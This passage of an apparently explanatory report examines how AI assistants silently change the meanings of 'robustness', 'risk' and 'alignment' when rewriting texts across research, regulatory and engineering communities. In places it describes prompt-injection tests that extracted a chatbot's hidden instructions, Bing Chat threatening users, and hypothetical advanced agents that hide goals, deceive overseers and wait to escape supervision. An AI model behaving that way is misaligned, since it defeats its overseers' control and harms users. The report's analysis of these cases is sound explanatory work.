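# How AI assistants change the meaning of safety terms between research communities

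## What it means for an assistant to change a term's meaning

People use AI assistants, the chatbots and writing tools built on large language models, to rewrite texts from one profession for readers in another. For example, a policy analyst might ask for a plain summary of a machine-learning paper, or an engineer might ask what a regulation requires of a product. Machine-learning researchers, policymakers, philosophers and engineers use many of the same central terms in AI safety, such as "robustness", "risk", "alignment", "safety" and "bias", but mean different things by them. An assistant can therefore copy a term exactly and still give the reader a claim that the original text didn't make.

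A sense is one of the meanings a word has in a given community or document. The source community is the original text's intended audience, and the reader community is the intended audience of the assistant's rewrite.

### A robust classifier

The following example is invented, though its figures are realistic. Researchers publish a paper on an image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. They call the classifier robust because it keeps 70% accuracy under small, bounded, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. A regulator asks an assistant for a summary, and the assistant writes that the system "is robust and performs reliably in unexpected conditions".

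The researchers measured robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack. The attacker may alter every pixel, but only up to a limit, and searches within that limit for the change most likely to make the classifier fail. A common limit is 8/255, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8 steps. A person will hardly notice a change that small.

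A score of 70% is good by the field's standards. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a leading model at 70.69% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, under the 8/255 limit. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled the results of 98 models at the same limit and found a mean of 53.44%. The most robust model scored 75.28%.

A regulator who reads "unexpected conditions" will think of fog, a dirty lens, a new make of camera, or people who were missing from the training data. None of these involves an attacker, and the resulting changes need not stay within 8 steps. Machine-learning researchers study robustness to such changes as a separate property. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) defines adversarial robustness as a model's ability to resist perturbation of its inputs, and distribution robustness as its performance when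 the data shift. It illustrates the second with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which species correlates strongly with background. A classifier trained on these pictures can learn the background instead of the bird, and then fail to recognize a duck in a field.

The assistant's sentence could still be true by luck, because the evidence is mixed on whether training a model to withstand attacks also helps it handle ordinary changes in its data. According to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), models trained this way became less robust to some ordinary corruptions, such as changes in contrast. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) describes a conflict between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shifts in the data. But *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution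 Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) cites several studies in which training against attacks improved performance on shifted data. Wang and colleagues also found gains, in theory and on synthetic data, when the misleading background cue was only moderately common. The classifier's performance in fog therefore can't be inferred from the 70% figure, and the assistant had no basis for its sentence even if the classifier does handle fog very well.

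The regulator also has a legal reason to read the word broadly. Article 15(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) points out that a system can be consistent on familiar data but consistently wrong once the data shift. After reading the assistant's summary, the regulator may conclude that the system meets the requirement even though nobody tested whether it does.

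### Silent sense change and its forms

A silent sense change is a rewrite in which a term will mean something different to its new readers than it meant in the source, with no notice of the change in the output. Because this depends on how readers understand the term, comparing the words of the two texts cannot show whether a silent sense change has occurred. If the assistant had written only "the system is robust", every word would have come from the paper, and the regulator would still have misread it. The change would not have been silent if the assistant had added a flag, which is a short note saying that the term has more than one sense and identifying the one used in the source.

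The change takes five main forms, and a single sentence can combine several. The examples here are also invented.

| Form | In the source | In the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one sense with another | "Robust", for resistance to chosen pixel changes | "Reliable in unexpected conditions" |
| Broadening | "Robust to small pixel changes" | "Resistant to attack", which also covers stickers on road signs and tampering with training data |
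| Narrowing | A rule that a system be "robust", meaning dependable in use | "The model must keep its accuracy under adversarial pixel changes" |
| Dropping a qualifier | "Robust to changes of at most 8/255" | "Robust to pixel changes" |
| Merging two senses | "Adversarial robustness rose and distribution robustness fell" | "The effect on robustness was mixed" |

Narrowing tends to occur in the other direction, when text goes from regulators to engineers. It is easy to miss because the result looks more rigorous than the original. The engineers get a test they can run, and when they pass it, they believe they have complied.

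Dropping a qualifier in this field removes much of the information, even though it looks like ordinary tidying. Bunzel gives a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for CIFAR-10 models when each pixel can change by at most 8/255, and 76.36% when the limit applies to the overall size of the change instead. For CIFAR-100, a related collection, the mean under the 8/255 limit is 32.12%. The three groups contain different models, so the comparison is rough, but "robust" without its limit and test collection could refer to any of these results.

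Sometimes the source leaves out information that an outside reader needs. Bunzel argues that papers on robust models rarely report how well an ordinary model does on the same task. A decision-maker who reads of 84% accuracy on untouched pictures therefore cannot tell whether robustness lowered accuracy by two percentage points or ten. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the compilation labels 93.6% of untouched pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. An assistant that describes such a model only as "robust" hides a loss of accuracy that was already hard to see in the source.

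When an assistant merges different meanings of a term, it can lose a finding entirely. The central result of Wang and colleagues is about how one kind of robustness affects another, and an assistant cannot report that result if it calls both kinds "robustness".

### Adaptation, error, vagueness and history

Most rewriting for a new audience changes words, and it should. Suppose the assistant had written: "After an attacker made tiny changes to the test pictures, the system still labelled 70% of them correctly. This does not show how it would cope with bad weather or new cameras." This version is a legitimate adaptation because it drops the word "robust" but makes the same claim.

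A factual error is a different failure and is easier to catch. If the assistant had reported 90% accuracy under attack, the statement would be false in every sense of "robust", and anyone who compared the summary with the paper would find the mistake. The same comparison wouldn't reveal a problem with "The system is robust", because the paper contains the same statement. The invented summary is an easy case because its second half spells out the wrong sense. Without "and performs reliably in unexpected conditions", the misunderstanding would remain, but nothing in the summary would show it.

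Vagueness is different again. Even among researchers who agree on what to measure, no rule fixes whether 70% or 50% is enough to earn the word "robust". The word then has one sense with a blurred edge, and an assistant that passes the blur on has been faithful. If it supplies a threshold of its own, it has narrowed the claim. (Two communities may also mean the same thing by a word and disagree about the facts, which is a real disagreement and not a verbal one.)

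Words also change meaning slowly within a community. *Temporal Concept Drift and Alignment* (2022) follows this process in controlled vocabularies, the lists of approved subject terms that libraries maintain, where concepts shift from one edition to the next. Concept creep, the gradual widening of a concept, is a similar process. A silent sense change, by contrast, happens in one step between two texts, and both senses of "robust" are already in use when the assistant writes.

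### The trouble with "concept drift"

"Concept drift" might seem a natural name for all this, but machine-learning researchers already use it for something else, and the collision is a small specimen of the problem. In their usage the "concept" is a statistical relation between a model's inputs and the target it has to predict, and drift is a change in that relation over time. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, write the inputs as X, the correct label as y, and their joint probability at time t as P<sub>t</sub>(X, y). Concept drift has occurred over a window of length w if

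P<sub>t</sub>(X, y) ≠ P<sub>t+w</sub>(X, y).

Drift can happen in two ways. In real drift, the probability of a label given the inputs, P(y | X), changes. For example, new strains of an illness may emerge, so that the same symptoms now point to a different diagnosis. In virtual drift, only the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, such as when a weather model trained on autumn data starts to receive winter data.

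Even machine learning researchers use "concept drift" in different ways. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some researchers reserve the term for continuous change and call an abrupt change "concept shift". Others apply it only to real drift and call virtual drift "data drift". *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that monitoring software can detect virtual drift without correct labels, but typically needs them to detect real drift. A hospital manager who hears that a diagnostic system "monitors for concept drift" may therefore have a tool that cannot detect when the same symptoms start to indicate a different diagnosis.

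Fields outside machine learning add more related terms. *Release Early, Release Often* (2015) discusses the statistical usage alongside work on the Semantic Web, where researchers study changes in the concepts of formal vocabularies. *Monitoring Term Drift Based on Semantic Consistency in an Evolving Vector Field* (2015) uses "semantic drift" both for gradual change and for cases in which different user communities reinterpret one concept. The second use is close to this report's subject but doesn't involve an assistant. An assistant summarising an essay on "concept drift in AI policy" for engineers could easily turn a complaint about how words are used into advice on monitoring data.

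### Why communities share words at all

One solution would be a single standard vocabulary, and there is demand for something like it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research, includes harmonized terminology among the foundations the field needs. But sociologists and historians of science have described how loosely shared words are useful too.

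Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where professional biologists depended on amateur collectors, trappers, patrons and university administrators. These groups wanted different things and never reached a consensus, yet the museum worked. Part of the explanation lay in what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects: things, concrete or abstract, that are flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs and "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". (That is yet another sense of "robust".)

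California itself was a boundary object. The amateurs' maps showed campsites, trails and places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same outline of the state, shaded to show ecological "life zones". Each group could work on its own map and still hand results to the other. Star and Griesemer distinguish four types of boundary object: repositories such as the museum's collection, standardized forms, objects with coincident boundaries such as the maps, and ideal types. An ideal type is a description vague enough to fit many local cases; their example is the concept of a species. Words like "robustness" and "safety" seem closest to ideal types. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) compares shared vocabularies to infrastructure, which people rely on and often fail to notice.

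The museum's method combined this flexibility with standardization. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, made collectors record each animal's habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook, so that even a collector who knew little evolutionary theory could supply data that a theorist could use. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, a later article, Star complained that users of the concept had concentrated on interpretive flexibility and neglected the rest of the model. Her complaint applies to safety terms. A loose word can serve two communities well if it comes with the details each needs, but a short summary tends to cut those details. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) applies the idea to AI regulation. It treats regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which developers and regulators examine a system together,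 as places to negotiate what the system and the applicable rules mean to each side.

*Trading Zone*, by the historian of science Galison, describes a related case from physics. Early in the twentieth century, Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein held different theories of what the mass of an electron was. Abraham and Lorentz thought it came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field, while Einstein rejected that programme. Some philosophers concluded that such theorists could not be discussing the same quantity. But all four accepted that their theories could be tested by measuring how far fast-moving electrons were deflected by electric and magnetic fields. When the data went against his theory, Lorentz wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin". Galison uses the term "trading zone" for a setting where groups can coordinate locally without agreeing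 globally, by analogy with peoples who agree on terms of trade while attaching quite different significance to the goods.

"Mass" kept a steady meaning because people in the laboratory shared a procedure. The regulator in the example has no such procedure, and received only the word, without the attack, the limit and the test pictures described in the paper.

### Counterfeit boundary objects

Lasser-Chere and colleagues propose the term "counterfeit boundary object" for a word that several communities share, each wrongly believing that the others read it the same way. Communities that share a genuine boundary object cooperate while knowing that their readings differ. The researchers also distinguish the counterfeit from a trading zone, where each local meaning has developed in its own setting. A counterfeit arises when a word moves from its home discipline to another and brings assumptions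 that do not hold there.

Psychological terms can change meaning when they are used in the governance of AI agents. "Learning" is the clearest case. A model learns in training, because exposure to data changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A governance document may then describe the deployed agent as learning from its conversations, even though its weights are fixed.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues draw a sharper contrast with the older work than the original texts do. Star and Griesemer's definition doesn't require the parties to know that their readings differ, and a museum collector could do the job well without knowing what a life zone was. Mutual awareness therefore looks less essential than Lasser-Chere and colleagues suggest. A hidden difference does damage when someone's decision depends on it. They also call the gap a "concealed incommensurability of meaning",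 which is stronger than the robustness example needs. The two senses of "robust" are easy to explain side by side, and one extra sentence would have kept the regulator from confusing them. Neither objection undermines the idea of mistaken mutual belief, which describes the regulator and the researchers exactly. An assistant that changes a term's sense without saying so creates a counterfeit boundary object in a single step, and anyone can compare the two texts involved.

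Lasser-Chere and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, which Microsoft opened to the public in February 2023. Within days it had produced declarations of love to a journalist and threats against users. Microsoft explained on its blog that long conversations could make the model "confused". The company limited the number of turns, ended conversations when users mentioned feelings, and introduced Precise, Balanced and Creative modes. Lasser-Chere and colleagues read these as ways to manage a confused person with a temperament. They suggest that if Microsoft had described the outputs as departing from their expected statistical profile, it might have thought sooner of software to detect such departures or of separate output filters.

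Lasser-Chere and colleagues concede that the case of Microsoft's turn limit is an illustration and shows no causal effect. They cannot show that other words would have led to other engineering decisions, and a turn limit is a sensible way to shorten the text a model has to process, whatever anyone calls it. They claim more narrowly that the vocabulary shaped which interventions were visible. This is also a causal claim, and they offer no evidence of what Microsoft's engineers considered and rejected. One could test it by giving engineers the same incident report in two vocabularies and comparing the fixes they propose. Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe their work as conceptual analysis and did not run this experiment.

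## Recording what each community means by robustness and risk

A person or program needs information about a term's possible senses to detect that a rewrite has switched from one to another. A sense inventory is a written list of these senses. Each entry defines one sense, names the people who use it, and gives a test that distinguishes it from the others.

### Writing an entry

The definition should come from something the community relies on, such as a statute, a standard or a widely used textbook. The group using the term should be described narrowly, because one field can use it in several senses. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that work in computer vision alone has used "robustness" to mean plain accuracy on unseen test images, generalisation across domains, steady performance on corrupted images, and resistance to attack.

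The test is the hardest part to write. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine observed that an ambiguous term can be both clearly true and clearly false of the same thing. A dark feather, for example, is light in weight but not in color. The writer of an inventory can look for a case like this for each pair of senses. If nobody can describe a situation in which the word applies in one sense but not the other, the two entries should become one.

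A useful test must also be answerable from the text alone. "Does an attacker choose the change?" meets this requirement because a paper on attacks will normally describe the attacker, but "Does the author have security in mind?" would require asking the author.

### The senses of "robustness"

Tamponi and colleagues split any claim of robustness into two questions, what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what"). They devised the scheme for AI systems, but it also fits the older senses of robustness and is a convenient format for the definitions below.

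| Sense | Users | Of what? | To what? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Machine-learning researchers who study attacks | A model's prediction | The worst change an attacker can make within a limit | Does someone choose the change to cause a mistake? |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Machine-learning researchers who study deployment | Average performance | Data unlike the training data | Does the claim compare two sets of data, with no attacker? |
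| Robust statistics | Statisticians | An estimate | Outliers and false assumptions | Would the claim make sense for a median? |
| Fault tolerance | Engineers | The service a whole system provides | Broken parts and invalid inputs | Could one check it by unplugging a component? |
| Robustness of a result | Philosophers of science | A conclusion | A change of method | Is the robust thing a finding? |
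| Article 15 of the AI Act | EU regulators and companies under the Act | A high-risk system's operation over its lifecycle | Errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations | Does the answer depend on the system's intended purpose and have legal consequences? |

Adversarial robustness has the most exact definition. Let f be a classifier, x an input, and ε (epsilon) the largest change the attacker may make. The classifier is robust at x if

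f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The words "for every" set this sense apart, because a single harmful change among billions of harmless ones is enough to break the condition. The formula also doesn't mention the right answer. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" satisfies it perfectly, so researchers usually report robust accuracy instead, which counts only correct labels. For text there are no pixels to nudge, so researchers may substitute words instead and look for the largest distance within which no substitution changes the prediction.

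A model is robust to distribution shift when its average accuracy on the data it is used on stays close to its average accuracy on data from the training distribution, even if individual predictions change.

In robust statistics, robustness means the stability of an estimate. Suppose nine people earn 30,000 a year and a tenth person earns 30 million. The mean income is about 3 million, while the median is still 30,000. Statisticians measure robustness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far off. One bad value is enough to do this to the mean, but it takes about half of the values to do it to the median.

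Engineers who work on fault tolerance distinguish between errors, faults and failures in a way that everyday language does not. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international vocabulary standard in which an error is a mistaken human action or system state, a fault is the way that error appears in the software, and a failure is the system's inability to do its job within specified limits. A fault-tolerant system can have faults without failing. The classic method is redundancy, such as an aircraft with three flight computers, where two can outvote a broken one. Khlaaf warns that hardware techniques transfer badly to software, because hardware parts fail at random while software fails systematically because of its design. For example, three copies of one image classifier would all misread a picture altered to fool it, so a vote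 among them would not correct the mistake.

For philosophers of science, a result is robust when several independent methods lead to it. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin collected estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, from phenomena as different as Brownian motion and the blue of the sky. The methods rested on different assumptions, so their agreement would have been a strange coincidence if atoms did not exist. Machine-learning papers also use the word in this sense, and "our results are robust" often means that the results held when the data set or random seed changed. An assistant that shortens this to "the system is robust" turns a claim about the results into a claim about the system.

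Tamponi and colleagues regard the definitions in AI as variations on one idea, stability of performance. If so, "robust" may be more like "ready" than "light". "Light" has several meanings, while "ready" has one and relies on context to show what something is ready for. This seems right for the machine-learning senses. The distinction makes little practical difference, though, because readers assume whatever context is usual in their own field, and they can be wrong about that just as they can misread an ambiguous word. An inventory should record what each community assumes when the text doesn't specify the context.

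### One classifier, three verdicts

A hypothetical classifier labels 1,000 test pictures with 95% accuracy when they are clean, 90% when someone blurs them, and 5% when an attacker alters their pixels within a small limit.

"The classifier is robust" is true in the distribution-shift sense, at least for this blur, because the model kept about 95% of its original accuracy. It is false in the adversarial sense, because at most 10% of the pictures can satisfy the formula: the 5% that survived the attack and the 5% that the model got wrong from the start, whose wrong labels may have stayed the same. The true share could be lower, since a stronger attack might have found more failures.

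To assess robustness under Article 15, a lawyer would need to know what the classifier is for as well as the three figures, and the answer to "robustness of what" could change the conclusion. Suppose that 50 of the pictures show pedestrians, and that the model recognises all of them when they are clean but none when they are blurred. If nothing else changes, accuracy falls only from 95% to 90%. Tamponi and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with two video systems. A filter that selects videos for children needs high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is harmless. A shoplifting detector may need high recall, meaning that it catches nearly all the shoplifters, even if it also raises false alarms.

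### Article 15 and its technical readings

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and systems that are "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It sets no metric or threshold and leaves the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It mentions redundancy and backup or fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so its meaning is closest to fault tolerance. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples, the inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes. The Act therefore largely treats what many machine-learning researchers call robustness as cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) wrote *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* partly to close this gap between legal terminology and machine-learning research.

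Engineers can't run a test for "appropriate", so several groups have supplied something they can run. They have ended up with quite different things.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) translates the EU AI Act into benchmarks for large language models and scores 12 models. The smaller ones generally did poorly on "technical robustness and safety". *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) instead provides a checklist of seven items: stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, deliberate injection of faults, backup components, simulated attacks, handover to a human, and whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The backup components and human handover are safeguards that can be inspected but don't yield a score.

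A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, divides robustness into five properties, including stability and sensitivity. In one example, testers evaluate a system that detects false reports. They take equal numbers of true and false reports, change 5% of the words at random, and check that the system still responds uniformly. A good result shows little about how the system would handle an attacker, who would pick the most damaging 5% to change.

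Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, went furthest and derived a pass rate, which software checks before each release of a system. Writing τ for a rate, they set the threshold at

τ<sub>deploy</sub> = max(τ<sub>floor</sub>, τ<sub>baseline</sub> − δ).

τ<sub>baseline</sub> is the level of robustness that the provider claims in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop the provider declares tolerable, and τ<sub>floor</sub> is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If a provider claims 90%, tolerates a drop of 5 points and faces a floor of 80%, the system must pass 85% of the tests. If the provider claims 82% with the same tolerance, the system must pass only 80%. A provider can therefore make the test easier by claiming less, and the floor limits how much easier. For now, though, the provider chooses the benchmark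 that sets the floor.

Paul and Nandy's robustness module tests a model with attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will process. In one case study, 200 attack prompts extracted a financial-advice chatbot's hidden instructions 23% of the time and got it to give prohibited advice 8% of the time. Paul and Nandy write that both figures "exceeded" the threshold, which is confusing because the formula sets a minimum pass rate and these are failure rates. More importantly, these tests mostly provide evidence for the Act's paragraph on cybersecurity, and little about what the chatbot does when its database goes offline.

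Turning the legal requirement into a number loses some of its meaning. Guldimann and colleagues note that legal drafters leave room for judges on purpose, and a fixed score removes that room. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the use, so 90% might be fine for one system and alarming for another. A score can even count against a system that behaves as the Act suggests. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that a system should be able to stop safely when it meets conditions outside its limits. A vehicle's vision system that shuts down in thick fog and hands over to the driver does what the recital describes, but it would score zero on a benchmark of foggy pictures that counts a missing answer as an error.

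Each of these groups is open about what it has done. Paul and Nandy insist that providers record every threshold and its justification, so that an assessor can dispute it. Guldimann and colleagues state that their results have no legal force, and Buscemi and colleagues call their mapping neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. The danger comes later, when an assistant summarises such a document as "Article 15 requires an 85% pass rate". That summary states the law too narrowly, and an engineer reading it has no particular reason to doubt it.

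### The missing standard

Official technical standards should eventually supply the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the subjects on which the Commission has requested harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. Authorities presume that a company following such a standard meets the corresponding legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity").

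The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both the project on robustness, "Part 5" of a series, and a separate part on accuracy.

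The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason for amending the Act. According to European Parliament Research, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Paul and Nandy's paper still gives the earlier date of 2 August 2026, so an assistant that summarises it may repeat that date.

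Even the draft standards' reference numbers have changed. In December 2025, AESIA named draft standard 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the same number for transparency. An inventory entry for Article 15 therefore needs a date and a link to the version it describes, or it will soon mislead people.

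### The senses of "risk"

"Risk" has at least as many senses, and they overlap more.

| Sense | Definition | Users | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | A model's average loss over a distribution of data | Learning theorists | Could one compute it without knowing whether anyone gets hurt? |
| Risk of harm | The probability of harm combined with its severity | Safety engineers and the AI Act | Does making the injury milder lower the risk, even if it is just as likely? |
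| Organisational risk | The "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | Managers who follow ISO 31000 | Can a pleasant surprise count? |
| Legal category | A class that the AI Act assigns mainly by type of use | EU regulators | Would the label stay if the system became twice as reliable? |
| Decision under risk | A choice with known probabilities | Decision theorists and economists | Does the word stop applying if nobody knows the probabilities? |
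| Existential risk | A threat of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential | Researchers on humanity's long-term future | Would recovery be impossible? |

In learning theory, the risk of a model f is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where x is an input, y the correct answer, ℓ a loss function that scores each mistake, and E the average over the whole distribution of data. Researchers estimate it by averaging over a sample and call the estimate empirical risk. If every mistake costs 1 and every correct answer 0, risk is simply the error rate. The invented classifier then has an estimated risk of 5% on clean pictures and 10% on blurred ones. Nobody needs to be in danger for this number to exist.

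Safety engineers start from harm. Khlaaf separates a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, from the risk, which depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is a language model that writes biased text, and the risk assessment adds a severity, "critical", and a likelihood, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Khlaaf complains that AI papers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. An engineer would consider a catalogue of "AI risks" that gives no probabilities to be a list of hazards.

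The sentence "The update reduced the system's risk" can be true in the first of these senses and false in the second. Suppose a program sorts 10,000 emergency patients into urgent and non-urgent cases. The old version makes 500 mistakes, 10 of which send home a patient with a heart attack. The new version makes 400 mistakes, but 40 of them do so. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, risk in the learning-theory sense has fallen from 5% to 4%. A safety engineer would find that the most severe harm is now four times as likely.

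The two would agree under a loss function that weights a missed heart attack more than about 4.3 times as heavily as any other mistake, because expected loss would then rise with the update as well. But a paper that reports "lower risk" often uses a loss chosen for convenience in training, and a hospital manager cannot tell this from a summary.

ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, has organisations in view. An effect in its sense is any deviation from what was expected, for better or worse, so a product that might sell far more than planned carries risk. Suppose a company buys insurance against lawsuits over its triage program. Its own risk goes down, while the patients are exactly as likely to come to harm as before. The drafters of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard for the AI Act, evidently foresaw the confusion. They define risk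 through the probability and severity of harm, limit the process to health, safety and fundamental rights, and state that the document "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". They also leave a blank of the kind found in Article 15: providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels. (Many engineers define safety itself through acceptable risk, so this gap carries over to another contested word.)

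The AI Act uses "risk" in two ways. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it uses "high-risk" as a label for certain uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses with this label, including software that scores exams or sorts job applications. An exam-scoring program normally gets the label however well it works. If an engineer's report calls an excellent program "low risk" and an assistant repeats this to a regulator, the regulator may conclude that the high-risk obligations don't apply.

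Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes five uses of "risk" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. When someone drives in fog, "risk" can mean an unwanted event that may or may not happen (a crash), the cause of that event (the fog), its probability (one in 10,000), or its expected size (0.02 deaths a year). Decision theorists use the word in a fifth way, calling a choice "under risk" only when the probabilities are known, and otherwise "under uncertainty". An economist might therefore write that the long-run effects of advanced AI are "a matter of uncertainty, not risk", meaning that nobody can put sound probabilities on them. If a summary for the public renders this as "economist sees no long-run risk from AI", readers will think the economist expects no long-run harm.

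Researchers on existential risk treat severity as fixed at the extreme and argue mostly about probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both human extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under this definition, a disaster that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, provided that civilisation could recover. Catastrophic risk is the wider term, and writers place its lower limit at different death tolls or amounts of damage, so an inventory should copy the limit from each document. The statement "the risk is small" needs particular care because a product engineer may take it to mean that no further action is necessary, while a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could call that probability small and still regard it as an emergency.

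## Recording what each community means by alignment, safety and bias

"Alignment" refers to a relation between two things, so a sense inventory must record both what someone wants to align and what they want to align it to. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) used these two questions to sort the machine-learning literature and arrived at three ideals: task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance.

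### The senses of "alignment"

| Sense | Align what? | To what? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that one can measure on a task | The developers' intentions | Does a wrong answer to a hard sum count against the system? |
| Social judiciousness | A system in use, together with its social setting | An outside moral or social standard | Does the verdict depend on what happens to society once people use the system? |
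| Takeover avoidance | The goal that a very capable future system pursues | Goals that don't lead it to take control from people | Could a system with a spotless record still be misaligned? |

Under task reliability, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of fully competent ones, so incompetence counts as misalignment. Researchers who use the word this way may "align" a vision model by getting it to describe pictures accurately. Social judiciousness concerns misinformation, inequality and polarisation, whether they come from skewed training data or from powerful people using AI for their own ends. Takeover avoidance concerns systems whose goals conflict with human interests and that may hide those goals until nobody can stop them.

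Three hypothetical systems illustrate the different senses of "alignment". A video recommender that maximises viewing time is aligned in the task sense, because it does what its owner wants, but misaligned in the social sense, because it leaves many viewers lonely. A translation program that makes frequent mistakes is misaligned in the task sense, though it doesn't threaten human control. An advanced agent that does every job perfectly while waiting for a chance to escape supervision would pass any behavioural test of task reliability, but it is what researchers who study AI takeover fear.

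Jha and colleagues' formal definition of takeover avoidance is too loose for an inventory entry. Under it, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world", which the lonely viewers' recommender arguably does. The table above therefore uses their summary, which limits this sense to the goals of highly advanced systems.

Work that improves one kind of alignment can harm another. Making a chatbot invent fewer facts improves its task reliability and pleases people who worry about misinformation. Some researchers who study AI takeover might still object, because a model that understands its situation better may also be better at deceiving its overseers. Jha and colleagues raise this as a possibility and leave open how often it happens. Even so, an assistant that writes "the update improved alignment" may be describing a change that some of its readers would consider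 a loss.

### From future machines to InstructGPT

Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, in research on keeping very advanced future systems from harming humanity. Academics and companies adopted it over the next few years. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to a problem that OpenAI's customers could notice immediately. Large language models often produced false, toxic or unhelpful text, and the researchers concluded that these models "are not aligned with their users". They attributed this to training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text on a web page, not to follow someone's instructions.

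Their remedy had three steps. First, contractors from a team of 40 wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-3 model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where answers should have used only facts from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

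Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values". On two standard tests of social bias, InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3, so a reader who takes "better aligned" in the social sense would wrongly expect a fairer model. The experiment also provides little evidence about the goals of a system far more capable than GPT-3. An assistant that tells a policymaker "OpenAI has shown how to align AI" has changed the meaning of "align". Stating whose preferences were used would have prevented this, but short summaries tend to leave out such qualifications.

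The older sense of alignment, takeover avoidance, is still in use, sometimes in wording that suggests the newer sense, instruction-following. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to "alignment with human intent" in a recital on the risks of powerful general-purpose models. The phrase is there to explain "unintended issues of control", so takeover avoidance is the closer match. Jha and colleagues complain that the Act doesn't specify which kind of alignment an auditor should check. Auditing a model for demographic bias requires quite different methods from auditing its ability to copy itself onto other computers.

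### Intentions, values and outcomes

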